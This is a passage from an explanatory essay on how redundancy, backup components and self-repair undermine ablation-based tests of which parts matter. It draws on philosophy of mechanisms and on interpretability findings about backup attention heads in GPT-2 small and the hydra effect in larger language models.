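# Redundancy, backup components and self-repair as problems for difference-making tests

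## What difference-making tests are and how redundancy defeats them

A difference-making test checks whether a part of a system matters for a behaviour by changing the part and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The most common version is removal. A geneticist disables a gene, a neuroscientist silences a patch of brain, or an AI researcher deletes a component of an artificial neural network, and each then checks whether the organism or network can still do what it did before. This method can fail because many systems contain spare or overlapping parts. Even if one part produces all of a behaviour, the behaviour may continue without it because other parts can take over. Philosophers of causation have discussed this problem for decades, and AI researchers have run into it more recently.

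GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, is a well-studied example. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced most of this ability to 26 small components called attention heads, and found that three of them copy the right name into the prediction. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed those three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, on the scale the model uses to score candidate words. This drop of about a tenth understates the three heads' importance, because eight other heads compensate for their loss. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

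*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) makes the same point with a simpler example, the human kidneys. Both kidneys normally regulate the concentration of the blood plasma, but either can do it alone. If one is removed, the other compensates, and measurements of the plasma show no change unless the body is under real strain. This lack of change does not show that the removed kidney had been idle.

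### Mechanisms and the parts that belong to them

In both cases, the part was removed to find out whether it belongs to a mechanism. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they are responsible for a behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that philosophers have broadly adopted a "minimal" definition close to this one, after a decade of competing definitions. Older definitions required more, for instance that a mechanism work regularly, whereas under the minimal one a mechanism may work only once.

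A mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something. Craver and his co-authors give the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Some of the worm's neurons and muscles are part of the mechanism for backing up, and others are not. Constitutive relevance is the relation between the parts of a mechanism and the behaviour it is for. It differs from having helped to bring the system about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with two questions about memory: how children develop the capacity to recall episodes from their lives, and how people encode such episodes. The first is about the system's history, while constitutive relevance concerns only the second, which is about what goes on inside it.

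The necessity test is a difference-making test in which the experimenter removes a part and checks whether the behaviour fails. For the worm, the experimenter inhibits a touch-sensitive neuron, taps the head, and watches whether the worm still reverses. Researchers apply the same test to circuits in neural networks. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with their connections, said to produce a given behaviour. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) gives a typical definition, calling a circuit necessary if deleting it from the model removes the behaviour. A circuit is sufficient if it exhibits the behaviour when added to some minimal remainder of the network. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, as we should expect when there is redundancy.

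### Mutual manipulability

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, did not want membership in a mechanism to rest on removal alone. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007) he proposed a two-way criterion called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a system's behaviour if, under the conditions that the explanation concerns:

1. it is in fact a part of the system;
2. some change to what the part does changes the behaviour;
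3. some change to the behaviour changes what the part does.

Removal is one way to meet the second condition, and stimulating the part is another. For the third, the experimenter sets the behaviour going and records from the part: tap the worm's head, and see whether the neuron fires. Craver also required the changes to be "ideal interventions" in the sense of the philosopher James Woodward, meaning that the change may reach the outcome only by way of the thing changed. A drug that silenced the neuron and also paralysed the muscles would show nothing about the neuron. (Craver, Glennan and Povich have since revised the criterion into one they call matched interlevel experiments.)

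The three conditions are enough to establish that a part is relevant. To establish that a part is irrelevant, Craver required both that changing the part does not change the behaviour and that changing the behaviour does not change the part. If only one of these holds, the rule does not settle whether the part is relevant.

In practice Craver was less cautious. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote a passage in which he rules out changes in blood flow as part of the mechanism for cognitive tasks. Blood flow in the brain does change when a person performs such a task, so the test from behaviour to part succeeds. He excludes blood flow only because preventing the increase would not prevent the person from performing the task. But a kidney would fail the same necessity test, since its activity changes with the body's needs and yet removing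 it changes nothing measurable. Excluding blood flow on this evidence therefore requires a further premise, that no backup would do the same job. That premise is plausible for blood flow and false for kidneys, and the removal experiment doesn't establish it in either case.

### Taking parts out of a transformer

Much of the recent experimental work on this problem uses language models, which suit it well. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that the experimenter knows the complete causal structure of a neural network, can read every variable at once, and can run long chains of interventions quickly, which nobody can do with a brain.

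Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It is a running sum, to which every component adds its output and from which later components read. The components come in layers, and each layer has two kinds. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. Writing $z^l$ for the stream after layer $l$, $a^l$ for the combined output of that layer's heads and $m^l$ for the output of its MLP layer,

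$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l.$$

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every candidate next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The 2.57 in the GPT-2 small experiment was the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

Because the residual stream is a sum, a head can affect the logits in two ways. Its output stays in the sum until the end and contributes a term to the logits. The output also changes what every later component reads, and so what those components add.

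To remove a head from this arithmetic, researchers have to replace its output with another one, because the next component needs a number as input. They call this ablation, and there are three main ways to do it.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally do not regard zero ablation as principled unless zero is the component's resting value.

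Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. For the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names in them. The average preserves the information that there is a name at this position but not which name it is. However, the average can be a value that no input produces. In an example that Mueller takes from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, but their mean is its centre.

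Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on a different input. This keeps the substitute realistic but adds noise. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effects of individual replacements varied a good deal, although the average behaved well.

The choice matters for more than tidiness. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on a single scale. Take a prompt on which a component has activation $a$, and a partner prompt with the opposite right answer, on which it has activation $a'$. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two and $\Delta = a' - a$. Replacing the activation with a value $v$ then amounts to a dose

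$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The intact model is at $\lambda = 1$, a full swap to the partner's activation is at $-1$, and the neutral midpoint is at 0. Suppose, for illustration, that the component's activation is $a = 4$ and the partner's is $a' = 0$. Zero ablation then has a dose of $-1$, a full swap. If instead $a' = 2$, zero ablation has a dose of $-3$, which pushes the component well past anything the pair of prompts would produce. So two laboratories that both "removed" a head may have applied quite different doses, and if later components respond in proportion to the dose, the laboratories will also see different amounts of compensation.

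### Total and direct effect

The two routes from a head to the logits call for two measurements. Following McGrath and colleagues, write $Y(u \mid do(Z = z'))$ for the value the output $Y$ takes on input $u$ when the experimenter forces the component $Z$ to the value $z'$. The total effect of changing $Z$ from $z$ to $z'$ is the change in the output when everything downstream may respond:

$$TE = Y(u \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(u \mid do(Z = z)).$$

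The direct effect is the change in the output when the experimenter changes the component and holds all the other components, $M$, at their original values $m(u)$:

$$DE = Y(u \mid do(Z = z',\, M = m(u))) - Y(u \mid do(Z = z)).$$

An ordinary ablation experiment measures the total effect. Finding the direct effect requires either a second, more artificial intervention or a calculation. If the final rescaling is also held fixed, the direct effect is the component's new contribution to the logits minus its old one. For both effects, a negative number means that the model's output went down.

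### Three toy systems

Real networks mix several kinds of redundancy, so we first consider them separately. X is the input, P the primary (the part that produces the output in the intact system), B a backup, N a part that counteracts P, and Y the output. Removing a part means setting it to zero. In Systems 1 and 2, every variable is either 1 (on) or 0 (off), and the input is on.

**System 1 (overdetermination).** Two parts are active at once and either alone would suffice:

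$$P = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = P \text{ or } B.$$

Removing P leaves B on, so Y stays on, and removing B likewise leaves Y on. In the stock philosophical example, which Mueller borrows from Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle together, and either rock alone would have broken it. In Mueller's network version, two neurons feed a third whose response levels off, so a second input adds almost nothing. Wang and colleagues use the same structure in a thought experiment with two identical circuits running in parallel.

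It is unclear how often System 1 occurs in language models. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates, though they expect more redundancy within a single task than across everything a model does. Mueller (2024) knew of no confirmed case in a large language model, and observed that several causes of one effect usually add up, so removing any one of them makes at least some difference. Kidneys are closer to System 1, although when one is removed the other does more than before, which does not happen in System 1.

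**System 2 (preemption).** Here the primary does the work and thereby keeps a sufficient backup from doing it:

$$P = X, \qquad B = X \text{ and not } P, \qquad Y = P \text{ or } B.$$

In the intact system, P is on, B is off and Y is on. Removing P also removes the condition that kept B off, so B comes on. Y again stays on, but this time the system has changed internally. McGrath and colleagues describe a numerical equivalent, which they call self-repair. In their toy model, the output is $x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. The extra term $f$ is zero as long as $x = u$, and becomes $u$ when an intervention changes $x$.

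Mueller classes the backup heads of GPT-2 small as a case of preemption, and writes that simple ablation would find the primary in such cases and miss only the backup. That holds when the backup is imperfect, as it is in GPT-2 small, where removing the three heads still caused a loss of 0.28. It doesn't hold in System 2, where the backup is complete and removing P alone has a total effect of zero.

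**System 3 (opposition).** This one uses ordinary numbers, with an input of size $x$:

$$P = x, \qquad N = -0.7P, \qquad Y = P + N.$$

The intact output is $0.3x$, the sum of $x$ from P and $-0.7x$ from N, which is always a fixed fraction of P with the sign reversed. Removing P therefore also reduces N to zero, and the output falls from $0.3x$ to 0. The loss is smaller than P's contribution of $x$ because N no longer subtracts $0.7x$. An observer who knows P's contribution and sees the small loss may well mistakenly think that something made up the other $0.7x$.

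The figure of 0.7 follows McGrath and colleagues, who found that in the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, later layers compensated for roughly 70% of the loss after an ablation. Only some of that compensation came from components that, like N, reduced their opposing effect. The rest came from later attention layers that increased their contribution, so System 3 models only the first mechanism. In McGrath and colleagues' own toy version, N cancels P completely, so removing P makes no difference, and they call this erasure.

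The table sets out what an experimenter would measure in each system.

| | Y, intact | Y, P removed | Total effect of removing P | Direct effect of removing P | Y, only B or N removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 (overdetermination) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| System 2 (preemption) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| System 3 (opposition) | 0.3x | 0 | −0.3x | −x | x |

The direct effect recovers P's contribution in Systems 2 and 3, because holding B at 0, or N at $-0.7x$, blocks the response that hid that contribution. It fails in System 1 because B was already on, so holding B at its original value keeps it on.

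System 3 also differs from the others in that it passes the necessity test when taken by itself, because removing P eliminates the output. But suppose other components add a further $5x$ to the output, as they would in a real network. Removing P then lowers the output from $5.3x$ to $5x$, a drop of under 6%, and a researcher who keeps only components with large effects would discard P.

### Two different errors

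Removal invites two mistakes, and it's easy to run them together because both start from a measurement of "no change".

One mistake is to call a working part irrelevant. P in System 2 produces the whole output, yet it scores zero on the necessity test. In System 1 the same mistake can be made about both P and B. The measurement is correct in each case, because the output would survive without the part. The mistake is to infer that the part was doing nothing. Someone who wants to shrink a network by deleting components may care only whether the system can do without a part, and for that purpose the test gives the right answer, at least as long as they delete one part at a time.

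The other mistake is to overlook a part that could take over, as B could in System 2. B does nothing in the intact system, so its zero is correct there, but the zero doesn't show that B would produce the behaviour if P failed. Measuring the direct effect corrects the mistake about P, giving it its full credit of −1 in System 2, but still gives B zero.

Gong and colleagues prove that in some networks a perfectly dormant backup has the same activation, the same single-ablation effect and the same influence on the output under tiny changes as a component that is truly irrelevant. System 2 gives an example if "P or B" is written as the smooth formula $Y = P + B - PB$, which gives the same answers for zeros and ones, and a part C is added that switches on and off exactly as B does but feeds into nothing. With P on, B and C are both at 0, and removing either changes nothing. Nudging B changes Y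 at a rate of $1 - P$, which is 0, and nudging C also changes Y at a rate of 0. Measurements of this kind, made on the intact system one part at a time, therefore give the same results for B and C. If P is removed first, removing B turns Y off, while removing C still does nothing.

System 3 carries the opposite risk. A researcher who sees that removing P lowers the system's output by less than P's direct contribution may mistake N for a backup, because N's output rises from $-0.7x$ to 0 when P is removed. Ahmad and colleagues call a part like N a counterweight, and argue that much of what others have reported as self-repair is of this kind. The rise in N's output looks the same in the data as a backup switching on, unless the researcher also checks what N was doing before P was removed.

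## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

Removing the three name-copying heads from GPT-2 small causes some later heads to take over the copying and others to stop counteracting it. To tell these two responses apart, we need to know how the model normally predicts "Mary".

### The task and the circuit

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object (the person who receives something) and John is the subject. The right name can be found by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100 and measured the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the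 right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences.

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. An attention head gives each earlier position a weight by comparing a query, computed from the residual stream at the current position, with a key computed at the earlier one. It then copies information from the positions with high weights. An early head can therefore change which positions a later head copies from by changing the later head's query. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from 0.

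| Class | Heads | Where they attend in the example | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | from "went" to the first "John" | a mark at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | the position of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "went" | the same position, found by way of the mark at "went" |
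| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from the final "to" to the second "John" | a signal that lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from the final "to" to "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | from the final "to" to "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | from the final "to" to one or both names | little, until the name movers are gone |

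The first three classes detect the repetition. The S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") then carry the repeated name and the position of its first mention to the end of the sentence, where both enter the name movers' queries. Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds of information by substituting S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences, and found that the name movers depend mostly on position. Scrambling the name information reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Inverting the position information reduced it to −0.99, which means "John" now had the higher logit.

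Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. For each head, they swapped in its output from a sentence with three unrelated names and measured the direct effect on the logits. Swapping the output of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and swapping that of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. They then used the heads' weights to simulate a name mover attending to a single name. That name was among the five words the head promoted most more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers scored 98% on the same test with the sign reversed. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies heads from their weights without running the model on any text, and it also classifies the three name movers as copying names and the two negative ones as suppressing them.

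### Removing the name movers

Most classes contain several heads that do much the same thing, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any other name movers. They mean-ablated the three they had found, all at once, and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18.

They then repeated the search for heads with a direct effect on the logits, this time in the damaged model. The heads that now contributed most had made a slight positive contribution before. Some were S-inhibition heads, which already belonged to another class. From the rest, Wang and colleagues kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name movers.

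The eight backup heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 attend and write much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it, and 9.7 seems to copy the subject of the clause, which is also "John". So before the removal, 11.2 and 9.7 were, if anything, pushing towards the wrong answer.

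Two of the backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, also cannot have changed in response to the removal of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, which holds only the output of earlier layers, so the removal cannot alter what 9.0 and 9.7 read or write. Their measured effect on the logits can grow only through the later MLP layers and the final rescaling. Head 9.0 was already writing in the intact model whatever it contributes to "Mary" in the damaged one, which fits its description as a head that behaves like a name mover. At most six of the backup heads can therefore have taken over anything.

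The discovery also exposed a weakness in a common check on circuits, which is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. The 26 heads pass this check fairly well, reaching 87% of the intact logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backups and the negative name movers came about as close to the intact model, so passing the check reveals nothing about the backups. (For this reason Wang and colleagues added a second criterion, completeness, which compares the circuit and the model after further removals.)

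### What the ratio of 1.9 means

Gong and colleagues repeated the removal in 2026, but used zero ablation where Wang and colleagues had used averages, and one sentence template instead of 15. The single template probably explains why the logit difference in their intact model is 2.57 and not 3.56. The removal lowered it by 0.28, or 11%, about twice the proportion in the original experiment.

They also removed all eleven name movers and backups, first one at a time and then in groups.

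| Heads removed | Sum of the drops, one head at a time | Drop when removed together | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

If each head contributed separately, the drops would add up and the ratio would be 1. Gong and colleagues found a ratio of about 1 for eleven heads chosen at random. A ratio above 1 means that the heads compensate for one another, so each looks less important when tested alone than when tested with the others removed. For a perfect backup like the one in System 2, the ratio would be infinite. The ratio of 1.9 indicates partial compensation.

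The redundancy is between the three name movers and the eight backups, and it appears only when both groups are removed. An experimenter who removed only one group would find a ratio slightly below 1 and might conclude that joint removal adds nothing to the single tests.

By the same numbers, removing the backups causes a drop of 0.30 when the name movers are in place. When the name movers are already gone, the drop is 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02, more than three times as large. Likewise, removing the name movers causes a drop of 0.28 when the backups are present to compensate and 1.00 when they are not.

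Even so, other components must also support the answer. After the eleven heads are removed, a logit difference of 1.27 remains, which still makes "Mary" between three and four times as probable as "John".

### The negative name movers

The small drop of 0.28 is the net result of much larger changes inside the model. Gong and colleagues measured each head group's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after removing the name movers.

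| Group | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

Gong and colleagues credit the eight backups with keeping the drop small. But by their figures, the backups replaced less than half of what the name movers had contributed, and the other 133 heads changed slightly more than the backups did.

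Those 133 heads include the two negative name movers. In the intact model these attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, though not by enough to change the model's answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model to hedge, since training penalises confident wrong predictions heavily. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) showed in *Copy Suppression* that this effect depends on the name movers. When they gave the negative heads the name-mover output from a sentence with unrelated names, the heads attended almost equally to both names, with a gap of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The negative heads single out "Mary" only because the name movers are promoting it, a behaviour that McDougall and colleagues call copy suppression. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads therefore have little left to suppress.

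McDougall and colleagues also calculated how much each head downstream of the name movers contributed to the compensation. They measured the change in each head's contribution to the logit difference after the removal, as a share of the total change. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. The other main group was heads that had not strongly opposed "Mary" before the removal and began to favour it afterwards.

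When the name movers promote a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers makes the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. Both changes raise the logit difference, so the total effect of the removal combines them, even though only the backup heads do anything that could replace a name mover.

Wang and colleagues found that head 10.7 favoured "Mary" after the removal. If the head were only a released counterweight, its effect should have fallen to zero, so some other change must have pushed it past zero.

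To isolate the backups' share, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response helps to preserve it. That is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, probably because other heads respond in turn when the backups are held fixed.

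### The dropout guess

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups come from dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's activations at each training step and so favors networks that can work with parts missing. But McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout does not explain such compensation in general. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, increased the self-repair of head 9.9 roughly in proportion to training time until an abrupt shift. The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads may be responsible, but does not test this.

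### Whether "backup" is the right word

The word suggests a spare that sits idle until something fails. Several findings count against that picture.

Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. In the repeat, the correct next token is the one that came next the first time. Most of the name movers, negative name movers and backups affected the prediction of that token, with the negative heads making it less likely. These sequences contain no indirect objects, and the researchers had not removed any part of the model.

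Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ran the model on a more general range of text and observed backup heads moving names even though the name movers were intact. They then returned to the original task and gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read. The backup heads began to move names there too. They conclude that both groups probably respond to the same signal, and that the name movers usually respond first and cancel it. On this view, the backup heads, which come later in the model, move names only if the signal is still present when the stream reaches them.

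This evidence is weaker than the rest. Rushing and Nanda do not report how often the backups move names on ordinary text, or how many of the eight do so, and they offer the observations in support of a hypothesis they call speculative. They also point out that giving a later head the residual stream from before the name movers amounts to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer in between. The transplant therefore shows that the backups can move names when given the name movers' input, but not which of the missing outputs had been suppressing them.

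Gong and colleagues' measurements of the intact model on the original task support the same conclusion. At the end of the sentence, the eight backups give the right name an average attention weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Head 10.6 gives it 0.29 but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference, and this contribution rises to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Across prompts, the size of the backups' output correlates with the size of the name movers' output. Ranking heads by this correlation alone places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 93% of the time.

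The backups respond gradually rather than switching on at a threshold. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers' output down in four equal steps, the backups' output grew at every step, by a total of 15%. Over the full removal, the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled. Because their output grew so much less than their contribution, the backups must already have been writing substantial output to the residual stream, and the removal mostly changed its content.

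"Backup" therefore describes what a head does on one task when certain other heads are missing. The same head can do the work itself on other text. A completely dormant backup would leave no trace in the intact model, but these heads leave several, so whether they belong to the mechanism for this task is a less stark question than it would be for a dormant head.

The membership of this group of eight is also not fully settled. Gong and colleagues made a second list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and whose weights copy names. The three with the largest direct contributions were the name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. They set aside the heads that came close to these three, which left five weak contributors. Three of the five are on Wang and colleagues' list of backups. The other two, 11.1 and 11.6, are not in the 26-head circuit. As a group, though,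 the five passed the tests for taking over when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers.

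## The hydra effect: measuring how later layers compensate

The backup heads in GPT-2 small might have been a peculiarity of one small model and one kind of sentence. McGrath and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger model that was recalling facts. They had set out to automate ablation studies, with an algorithm that removes components repeatedly, and noticed that the rest of the network changed as they went. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. (They admit that the name is not quite right, because the model does lose something on average.)

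### Removing one layer from Chinchilla 7B

McGrath et al. studied a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They prompted it with 1,209 unfinished factual statements from the Counterfact dataset, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). For each prompt, they measured how much each attention and MLP layer mattered to the logit of the token that the intact model considered most probable.

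"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" measures a layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is calculated by multiplying the layer's output by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, with the final rescaling held at its value in the intact run. The total effect is calculated by resample ablation, averaging the results over substitute outputs from 15 other prompts.

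McGrath et al. expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. Suppose a layer adds 1 to the logit for "baseball". Ablating the layer should remove that 1. But later layers also read its output, and some of them presumably need it to make their own contributions, so the logit should fall by more than 1. It can fall by less than 1 only if something downstream changes in a way that raises it.

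For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did reduce the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, where few later layers remain to compensate.

To find out which layers were responsible, McGrath and colleagues compared two runs on each prompt. They recorded the direct effect of each of the 64 attention and MLP layers, first with the model intact and then with one layer ablated. Layers before the ablated one cannot change, and the ablated layer's own direct effect falls to about zero, so any other difference between the runs is a response to the ablation.

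In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute considerably more than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers barely changed. Many of the MLP layers had been pushing the token's logit down and now pushed it down less, as N does in System 3. This method tracks only what each layer adds to the logits, so it can't show whether layer 20 also replaced information that other layers would have read from layer 18.

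### How much the later layers restored

For a single number per ablation, McGrath and colleagues added up the downstream changes and called the sum the compensatory effect. If the experimenter ablates attention layer $k$ out of $L$ layers, it is

$$CE = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta DE(a^l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta DE(m^l),$$

$$\Delta DE(z^l) = DE_{\text{ablated}}(z^l) - DE(z^l).$$

Here $DE(z^l)$ is the amount that layer $z^l$ directly adds to the token's logit, so it is positive when the layer raises the logit. The direct effect of *removing* the layer has the opposite sign. The first sum covers the attention layers after the ablated one. The second covers the MLP layers and starts at $k$, because each layer's MLP runs after its attention.

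As long as the final rescaling stays fixed, the logit is a sum of such contributions, so it changes by the compensatory effect minus the ablated layer's original contribution. If a layer contributed 1 and the compensatory effect is 0.7, the logit falls by 0.3. McGrath and colleagues had expected breakage, which would give a negative compensatory effect.

They calculated this for every single-layer ablation on all 1,209 prompts. For each layer, they fitted a line relating the compensatory effect to the layer's direct effect across prompts. The fit was best at attention layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. It was poor for early layers, which have almost no direct effect and affect the output through later layers, and for the last layers, which have almost no layers after them to compensate.

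The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not the share of the loss that the model recovered. If a layer contributed 1, 2 and 3 logits on three prompts, and later layers restored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the line would explain all of the variance although nine-tenths of the loss remained. The slope of the line gives the share recovered, and it was below one at every layer past layer 13. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

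The source of the compensation also changed with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an early layer, most of the response came from later attention layers. By layer 22 the MLP layers predicted the response considerably better, and at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers that reduced their opposition. So layer 23, which had the best fit, shows very little of the hydra effect in the strict sense, in which a later attention layer does more. The paper attributes the 92% to the hydra effect in one place and to the hydra effect together with "a decrease in MLP erasure" in another, which fits the data better.

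### Why dropout is not the explanation

Dropout does not explain compensation in general, because the Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers at random. Dropout could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues guessed that it had produced the backup heads.

Later evidence gives dropout an even smaller role in explaining compensation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven families of open models, each layer partly reversed the output of the layer before it, even when nothing had been removed. Scaling the earlier layer's output up or down made the reversal grow or shrink almost in proportion. When that output was cancelled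 altogether, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly in the early layers.

The two families without this pattern were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively suggest that dropout, which both designs include, may be the reason. If so, dropout discourages one kind of mutual correction between layers. But comparing two families with five gives only weak evidence. GPT-2 also has backup heads without this layer-by-layer reversal, so backup heads and the reversal are at least partly separate phenomena.

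If dropout is not the cause, the compensation is odd, because a language model in normal use never loses a layer and parameters that guard against such a loss seem wasted. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes damage a component, so a network that can compensate for the damage learns better. They call this "natural dropout" but did not test the conjecture.

### Single heads on ordinary text

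A whole attention layer is a crude thing to remove, and factual statements are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time, on text like that on which the models had been trained. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

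If the logit had fallen by 0.7, the result would be $-0.2$. Rushing and Nanda treat a negative result for a helpful head as downstream breakage, which they did not study. Unlike the compensatory effect, their measure counts everything between the head and the logits, including the final rescaling, which McGrath and colleagues held fixed.

They tested several sizes of Pythia (a family of open models built for research), GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. They used a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, for the Pythia and GPT-2 models, and fewer for Llama-7B. A head has a sizeable direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so they averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest.

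Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, even those in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Pythia models run attention and MLP in parallel, so only the final rescaling can compensate for a last-layer head.

The repair was partial, and for most of the repaired heads the correct token's logit still fell by a small but noticeable amount. The amount of repair also varied a great deal. Rushing and Nanda write that a claim such as "late heads are repaired by 70%" fails immediately, because repair differs between heads in the same layer and between tokens for the same head. They had suspected that the weak correlations in the Chinchilla study came from removing entire layers, but some single heads also showed no clear relation between direct effect and change in logit. One head in Pythia-410M had a large direct effect that did not predict the change in the logit at all, which suggests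 that the model compensated almost completely for its removal.

On some tokens the repair overshot, and the model did better without the head. This makes averages hard to interpret. Suppose a head contributes 0.01 to the logit on some token, and ablating it raises the logit by 0.05. Self-repair is then 0.06, or 600% of the direct effect, and a few tokens like this can dominate the mean. Rushing and Nanda tried limiting each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, and advise treating the results as a rough guide. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that the process is so irregular, and attribute much of the apparent noise to ablations of uncontrolled strength.

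The measure starts from the direct effect, so it misses heads that work through other heads. Rushing and Nanda mention, as an informal observation, that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. However, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed only 4.7% of what GPT-2 medium gains from seeing text repeated, and only 3.6% in GPT-2 large, which the paper interprets as compensation. The same removal did matter in four other models, so the effect of losing these heads seems to depend on the model.

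### Does partial repair hide important components?

Rushing and Nanda give both sides of the argument over how much this should worry people who use ablation.

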